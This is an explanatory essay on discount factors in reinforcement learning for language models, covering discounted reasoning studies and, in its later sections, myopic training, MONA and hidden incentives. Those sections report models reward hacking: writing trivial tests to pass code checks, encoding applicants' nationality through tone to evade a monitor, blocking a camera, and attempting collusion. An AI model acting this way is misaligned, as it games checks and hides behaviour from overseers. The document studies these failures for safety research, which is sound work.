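If each turn is 500 tokens long, a γ of 0.99 per turn corresponds to about 0.99998 per token. The two are interchangeable only if every turn has the same length. Suppose one plan takes 5 turns of 4,000 tokens and another takes 10 turns of 500 tokens, and both always succeed. An agent that discounts per turn prefers the first plan, although it uses four times as many tokens, while an agent that discounts per token prefers the second. Neither agent counts the time a tool takes to run, so a test that runs for an hour adds no more discounting than a search that returns at once.

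### Why γ is usually 1

According to Yang and colleagues, γ is commonly set to 1 for language models because episodes have finite length, which keeps the total reward finite without discounting. Liu and colleagues also observe that successful token-level training tends to combine a single final reward with γ = 1. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that standard pipelines for learning from human feedback have not used discounting. Some papers omit γ altogether. For example, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines its MDP for multi-turn agents with only states, actions, transitions and rewards. These papers are good evidence of how published methods treat discounting, but weaker evidence for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose such settings.

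The choice of algorithm can also determine the discount factor γ. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, generates several answers to each prompt. To score each answer, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model then becomes more likely to produce the answers with positive scores. To use GRPO for agents that act over many turns, researchers often treat the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively sets γ to 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly.

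*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues against using γ below 1 during training, even if γ later rises to 1. The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response, so discounting would suppress the signal that training is meant to optimise. This objection is strong at γ = 0.99 but weak when γ is very close to 1. At γ = 0.99999, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 99 per cent of its weight.

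### Length against accuracy

Suppose a model can write a 1,000-token answer that is right 80 per cent of the time or a 4,000-token answer that is right 90 per cent of the time. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. With the token as the step, the longer answer is better when

0.9γ⁴⁰⁰⁰ > 0.8γ¹⁰⁰⁰, or γ > (8/9)^(1/3000) ≈ 0.99996.

At γ = 0.9999, the short answer is worth 0.72 and the long one 0.60, so the optimal policy gives the short answer, even though it is ten percentage points less accurate. At γ = 0.99999, they are worth 0.79 and 0.86, so the optimal policy gives the long answer.

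The smaller the gain in accuracy from a longer answer, the higher γ must be for the longer answer to be optimal. If the short answer were right 89 per cent of the time, the threshold would rise to about 0.999996. A designer who wants the most accurate answers has to set γ above the threshold for every such choice or leave rewards undiscounted, in which case nothing discourages unnecessary length.

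*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that advanced reasoning models write much longer answers than they need, even to "What is 2+3=", and suggests that discounting may be necessary for them. It also proposes training one model with several values of γ, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible" or "Take as much time as needed". The user could then choose between speed and accuracy by changing the prompt.

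### A study of discounted reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a discount could shorten answers without making them less accurate. For each answer, the reward is

R = γᴷ · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward),

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the formatting tags don't count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

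The researchers trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They penalized each model for drifting from a reference copy, which they updated periodically. Without this penalty, a model could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounted models generate fewer tokens per answer, so where this difference mattered, the researchers adjusted the number of answers to give both versions similar amounts of training data.

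Two of the models were trained and tested on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The other two were trained on part of a third dataset, DeepScaleR, and tested on four other sets of problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solved with its first answer.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting | Mean tokens without → with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
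| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
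| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The GSM8K and MATH figures are the most reliable, because they average over three training runs and ten evaluations of each. The large gains on other benchmarks are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.3 percentage points amounts to fewer than two problems.

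The researchers also chose γ to avoid a loss of accuracy. Among the discounted settings that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, they reported the one with the shortest answers. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for these models and that accuracy also matched in the tests, but not that a γ chosen without this search would work.

### What the "no trade-off" claim assumes

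Ayoub and colleagues argue that there is no trade-off between accuracy and length up to a threshold that depends on the model and the problem. Their proof uses Blackwell optimality, but compares only the policies in a restricted class, such as those that a particular model can represent. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately

p · [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)],

where p is its probability of success and L is the average length of its successful answers. As γ approaches 1, differences in p decide first, and L only breaks ties. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore as accurate as any in the class and has the lowest L among the most accurate ones.

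The theorem only justifies dropping tokens that contribute nothing to accuracy. In the earlier example, the Blackwell-optimal policy still writes the 4,000-token answer because that answer is more accurate. When the discount factor is below the Blackwell threshold, the usual trade-off between length and accuracy returns.

The theorem assumes a finite length limit and a reward of exactly 0 or 1 at the end, which the checker must assign without error. The proof that a threshold exists also requires a finite class of policies. A language model in training assigns probabilities to tokens, so it has infinitely many possible policies. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the deployed model, which always picks its most probable token. Only finitely many such policies exist, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find the best one.

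They also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the threshold, but it is even less practical here because the states are pieces of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

If no answer exceeds H tokens and the most accurate policy succeeds with probability p, that policy's discounted value is at least γᴴp. The discounted-optimal policy has at least the same discounted value, and a policy's accuracy can't be lower than its discounted value, so its accuracy is also at least γᴴp. With H = 4,096 and γ = 0.99999, the discounted-optimal policy keeps at least about 96 per cent of the best accuracy.

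### How a tiny discount can have a large effect

In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, Ayoub and colleagues set 1−γ to 0, 1 × 10⁻⁷, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Stronger discounts gave shorter answers but could reduce accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the expected trade-off between accuracy and length.

The discount is too small to support that explanation. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, even the strongest discount removes less than 0.08 per cent of the reward for a correct answer. By the bound above, an optimal policy would lose less than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, so any larger loss must come from the way the model learns.

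GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, but half have 200 reasoning tokens and half have 400. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, their rewards are 0.99998 and 0.99996. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the scores are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which weakens this effect when γ is extremely close to 1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the difference in length has almost no influence on the scores.

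Any γ below 1 makes the shorter of two equally accurate answers optimal, but how strongly training favors the shorter one depends heavily on the algorithm. The same γ could have a much weaker effect with a method that doesn't rescale rewards.

### Discounting is not the same as a length penalty

A designer can also shorten answers by subtracting a fixed penalty c from the reward for every token. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting in their setting. The equivalence holds approximately when γ is near 1 and every attempt succeeds, but the two methods can favour different policies if some attempts fail.

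A discount multiplies the reward, so its effect depends on the chance of success. If 3,000 extra tokens raise accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, they are worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.99996. If they raise it from 10 to 20 per cent, they are worthwhile when γ is above about 0.9998, because the chance of success doubles. With a fixed penalty c per token instead of a discount, the extra tokens are worthwhile in both cases when c is below about 0.000033.

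A fixed penalty per token also applies to wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 tokens of reasoning give a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard problem, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.00003 per token makes the expected return of the attempt −0.01, so giving up immediately is better. With discounting instead of a penalty, the expected return is slightly positive at any γ above 0.

However, discounting does nothing to shorten wrong answers. Suppose two policies are both right 80 per cent of the time with 1,000-token answers, but one writes 500 tokens when it is wrong and the other writes 10,000. Their discounted values are equal at every γ, although their mean lengths are 900 and 2,800 tokens. The theorem on shortest answers therefore applies only to correct answers, whereas the lengths in the experiments are averages over all answers.

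### Different discounts for different rewards

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses different values of γ for rewards that concern the whole answer and rewards that concern a particular mistake. Its experiments used PPO to train a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. A low γ worked better for a penalty on repeated text because it linked the penalty to the tokens that caused it. A higher γ worked better for the reward for a correct answer and for the penalty on exceeding the length limit.

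Lowering γ for the correctness reward also made the model switch between approaches more often and quickly give up on those that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. If γ was too low, performance fell. One would expect this behaviour from a more myopic policy, but a lower γ also weakens the learning signal for early tokens, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Finishing a task in fewer turns

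Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used discounting to train a research agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), step i of a successful run with T steps receives a reward of

r · γᵀ⁻ⁱ,

where r is the reward for the outcome. Moonshot does not give the value of γ. If it were 0.95, the first step would receive 0.63r in a 10-step run and 0.32r in a 23-step run. The last step receives r in both. This matches the common policy-gradient update that leaves out the factor γᵗ.

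The decay applies only to correct runs. If failure has a negative reward, discounting it would make a slow failure score higher than a quick one.

Moonshot AI says that the decay encourages shorter and more efficient exploration. But longer runs can also help. In an early test, a system for discarding unneeded documents led the agent to use 30 per cent more iterations, and the agent performed better because it gathered more information. A γ that is too low could discourage useful searching as well as wasted steps.

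In a more controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns and brought the model close to binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. Liu and colleagues put the optimum at about 5.6 turns, the base-2 logarithm of 50. The exact minimum is six turns in the worst case and 4.86 on average, because some early guesses are correct by luck.

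If the only reward is for finding the number and there is no turn limit, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on is also optimal at γ = 1, although it takes 25.5 guesses on average. Any γ between 0 and 1 makes a faster strategy better. Researchers who use GRPO can get a similar effect by lowering the maximum number of turns, but a strict limit also cuts off hard tasks that need more turns.

### Discounting is not the same as λ

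PPO often estimates how good an action was with generalised advantage estimation, which has a second parameter, λ, also between 0 and 1. The method adds up the critic's temporal-difference errors, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), so that the advantage of the action at step t is

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ doesn't appear in the objective, so unlike γ, it can't change which policy is optimal. Both reduce the weight on later errors, because they appear as a product. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, an error 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004, the same as a reward 1,000 tokens later at γ = 0.99. If the critic's values are exact, the later errors average zero, and the expected advantage is the same for every λ. A lower γ changes the values themselves, so it can change the expected advantage even with a perfect critic.

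With an imperfect critic, λ does affect learning. A larger λ reduces bias but increases variance, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) explains. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that at γ = 1 and λ = 1 the advantage is the run's total reward minus the critic's estimate, so the final result counts fully at every token. When λ is below 1, the final result counts less at a token the more tokens the model generates after it, including those in later turns, so the advantage estimates for early decisions depend more on the critic's accuracy. Text from the environment, such as a search result, adds no decay.

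Several methods therefore use separate values of γ and λ for turns and tokens. *VAGEN* (2025) calculates advantages for whole turns first, then for tokens. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains models to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, using one pair of values within turns and another between them. *VETTA* (2026) uses the turn-level estimate to set the credit for a whole response and the token-level estimate to adjust it within the response. By setting γ = 1 for tokens and a lower γ for turns, a designer can encourage an agent to finish in fewer turns without discouraging it from thinking at length in each one.

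## Experiments on short-sighted agents, power and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Some hacks take a single action, but others need several steps of preparation before they give any reward. An agent with a low γ gains less from such preparation, so lowering γ might discourage these hacks. It might also discourage useful plans, since they need preparation too.

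### POWER in a maze

POWER, the average optimal value obtainable from a state over many reward functions, is highest in different parts of a maze at low and high γ. Suppose each cell has a random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. At γ near 0 only the next step counts, so a cell with k options has a POWER of k/(k+1). POWER is therefore 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three passages meet, regardless of where the cell is in the maze.

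When γ is near 1, the agent can walk to the best cell anywhere and lose little reward to discounting, so its distance from the other cells matters more. In a corridor of 20 cells with one side cell attached to the second, the second cell has the most POWER when γ is near 0, because it is the only junction. When γ is near 1, the tenth cell has the most, because it is closest to the others on average.

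Computed maps of larger mazes follow the same pattern. At γ = 0.01, all junctions have roughly equal POWER, while at γ = 0.99, POWER peaks at a few cells near the centre. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, the distribution of POWER depends on nearby cells at γ = 0.1 and on cells farther away at γ = 0.99.

These peaks can look more important than they are, because each map has its own colour scale. Turner and colleagues' bound implies that neighbouring cells differ very little in POWER when γ is near 1. In the corridor, the tenth cell's POWER exceeds the junction's by less than 0.002 at γ = 0.999. The maps are also based on optimal policies and random rewards, so they do not show whether a lower γ would restrain an agent that has learned from experience.

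### Replacing future reward with approval

An agent with γ = 0 has no incentive to prepare for any plan, useful or harmful. A low γ above 0 gives only partial protection against harmful plans, because even at γ = 0.5 a reward of 1,000 ten steps away is worth almost 1 now.

Lowering γ also favours whichever reward comes sooner, and that reward may come from a hack rather than an honest solution. Suppose an honest solution gives a reward of 1 after 5 steps, and a hack gives 1 after 15 steps and another 1 after 20. The honest solution is better when γ is below about 0.945. If the hack's first reward came before the honest solution's, the hack would be better at every γ.

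Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine γ = 0 with a second reward that supplies the missing foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent learns to take the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the ordinary immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The approval estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a scoring rule or another model. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training rewards only the steps that look useful to the overseer in advance.

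If the approval equals the expected V⋆ of the next state, the agent's policy is optimal, for the same reason that reward shaping with V⋆ works at any γ. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert.

According to the paper, an ordinary agent can gain by influencing every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the current state and its two immediate rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action, but not to set up a deception that would increase its reward at a later step.

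### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments they had built to reward a multi-step hack. In the two with language models, both methods used the same reward at each step. Only ordinary training also credited each action with the rewards that followed it.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

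Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the later score for the code, which gives the model an incentive to write easy tests. In one problem, which asked for a list of numbers to be sorted, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it relied on code that returned a constant. On the sorting problem, the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

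In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The experimenters generated the data so that the rewarded decision always matches the applicant's nationality, but matches whether income exceeds expenses only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

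The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than for Welsh ones. Its score fell sharply when the experimenters changed only the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

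The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. In this environment, the experimenters could calculate policies exactly and vary the number of steps over which the agent optimised.

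With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time behaved as intended, and longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, although it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

Unlike a discount, a horizon of a fixed number of steps gives no weight to rewards beyond it. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could optimise over more steps without hacking. But a designer rarely knows how many steps the shortest hack takes. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the return. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

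### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens later. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with a real outcome, the decision a frozen model made from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to vary the tone of its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality. It was still optimising a single step, but the reward for that step now included the result of the next one.

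In the extreme case, where the overseer waits for the whole task to finish and calculates approval from the total reward, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, although γ is formally 0. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to be safest when the overseer predicts how he or she would finish the task, but they usually prefer a less strict version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.

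How the overseer judges each step affects what the agent can achieve. Suppose step A leads to a reward of 5 whoever continues, while step B leads to 10 if the agent continues and 2 if the overseer does. An overseer who imagines finishing the task alone approves of A, so the reward is 5 instead of 10. If the overseer can predict the agent's skill, they approve of B, but they may also approve of plans that are harder to check.

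Some good plans will look bad to any available overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move. Giving up such moves brings no safety benefit in Go, because the reward is exactly right. The programming task had a faulty reward, and the agent trained with MONA earned less of it during training but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting the reward would usually be enough.

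MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Shorter steps would leave less room for such hacks, but the overseer would have to judge more steps, each further from the final result.

### A partial replication

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results of a version trained with PPO and then tested approval learned from data. The learned approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of hacking.

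| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released results | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast using the original data, not a new training run. The third row comes from a run of only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training could produce a competent agent or cause hacking to return.

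The PPO version also shows that γ alone is a poor guide to an agent's horizon. The published code sets γ = 1 but cuts each run into one-step episodes before the update, so the agent is completely myopic.

### Selection outside the inner objective

Conversely, an agent trained with γ = 0 may learn to act for the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

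| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is optimal only when γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0 the agent should always defect, and agents trained by a standard policy-gradient method almost always learned to do so.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. Each agent's own updates still used γ = 0, but agents in large populations with short intervals between replacements often learned to cooperate.

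The outer loop compares agents whose rewards reflect the effects of their own past actions. Over 100 steps that begin just after a cooperative action, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 in total. One that always defects earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 for 99 steps, or −49. Selecting agents on this total favours cooperation, even though every inner update favours defection. The outcome depends on whether selection or the inner updates have the stronger effect. A low γ in the inner objective therefore limits the horizon of the inner updates but not that of the outer loop.

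Population-based training favoured cooperation even when it compared rewards after every step. An agent that is defecting has probably defected before, so its current reward is already lower. A different outer loop maximised the sum of the latest rewards, and cooperation appeared only when that sum covered more than one step.

In a further test with γ = 0 and no outer loop, a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated persistently in 10 of 30 runs. This required a special starting point, including an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. From ordinary starting points, the agent always learned to defect.

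As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in some small populations, where it still reached 20 per cent.

The remedy did not work in the simulated news service, where showing an article always increases a user's interest in similar articles, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster than the other training method, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Because the simulation guarantees that users will change, the evidence is the difference between the two methods.

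Developers of large models also apply selection that is not part of the inner objective when they train several versions and keep the one that does best on long tasks. Doing this with MONA-trained models would restore some of the pressure that MONA removes, but choosing once among five finished models is much weaker selection than replacing a fifth of a large population every few steps.

### What a trained model pursues

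The discount factor γ affects how training changes a policy, but the trained model doesn't necessarily have the discounted return as its own goal. Richard Ngo questioned myopic training in 2020 partly because a model may itself learn to optimise for something while it carries out a task. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid them. A model could still pursue such hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.

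Far-sighted approval makes this objection harder to dismiss. Suppose one model wants the overseer's approval and another wants the long-term result the overseer has in mind. As long as the overseer judges each step correctly, both take the same actions and receive the same reward. They act differently when the second model finds a method it expects to work but the overseer would reject. Training can correct this only if it includes such cases.

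Turner describes a scenario in which agents learn goals such as staying active and gathering resources because pursuing these goals helped them complete tasks during training. Turner calls the details implausibly specific and uses the scenario only as an illustration. The theorems on retargetable agents answer part of the objection if, as Turner argues, useful training processes are often retargetable.

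In one MONA experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO training in Camera Dropbox from a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. The hacking therefore did not persist once the agent stopped receiving reward for it, at least in a small network that kept training on the same task.

The other result came from a mistake in one loan experiment. The experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model could earn a bonus by mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone. The experimenters think the model rarely mentioned nationality before this training, so it was seldom rewarded for doing so. Its behaviour depended on what it had learned earlier as well as on the new reward, which calculating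 the optimal policy would not have shown.

One could test the objection directly by training a model with MONA, then putting it in a situation with no overseer where a multi-step hack is possible. If the model hacked there, its training horizon would have been a poor predictor of the horizon of its goals.

### From toy environments to large systems

A small environment can refute a general claim. Krueger and colleagues' two-action game proves that setting γ = 0 in the inner objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Small environments also make causes easier to identify, because experimenters can change the horizon without changing the rewards, or change only an applicant's nationality.

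The experiments provide much less evidence about how often a problem will occur, because the experimenters chose tasks where the hack would increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two models could earn more by agreeing who would win each round. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the models tried several ways of colluding but always returned to competitive bidding, so the experiment could not test MONA. They thought the likely cause was the learning set-up. One system may therefore fail to learn a higher-reward multi-step strategy that another system learns with better training.

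The language-model tests had only two steps, and the tests with more steps used small grids. In the programming task, the experimenters told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored.

The loss in capability is especially hard to generalize to larger systems. In Camera Dropbox, the experimenters could calculate perfect approval because they already knew the intended solution. An overseer of a large system would have to judge steps in plans that nobody has carried out before, which are also the plans where a more capable system would be most useful.
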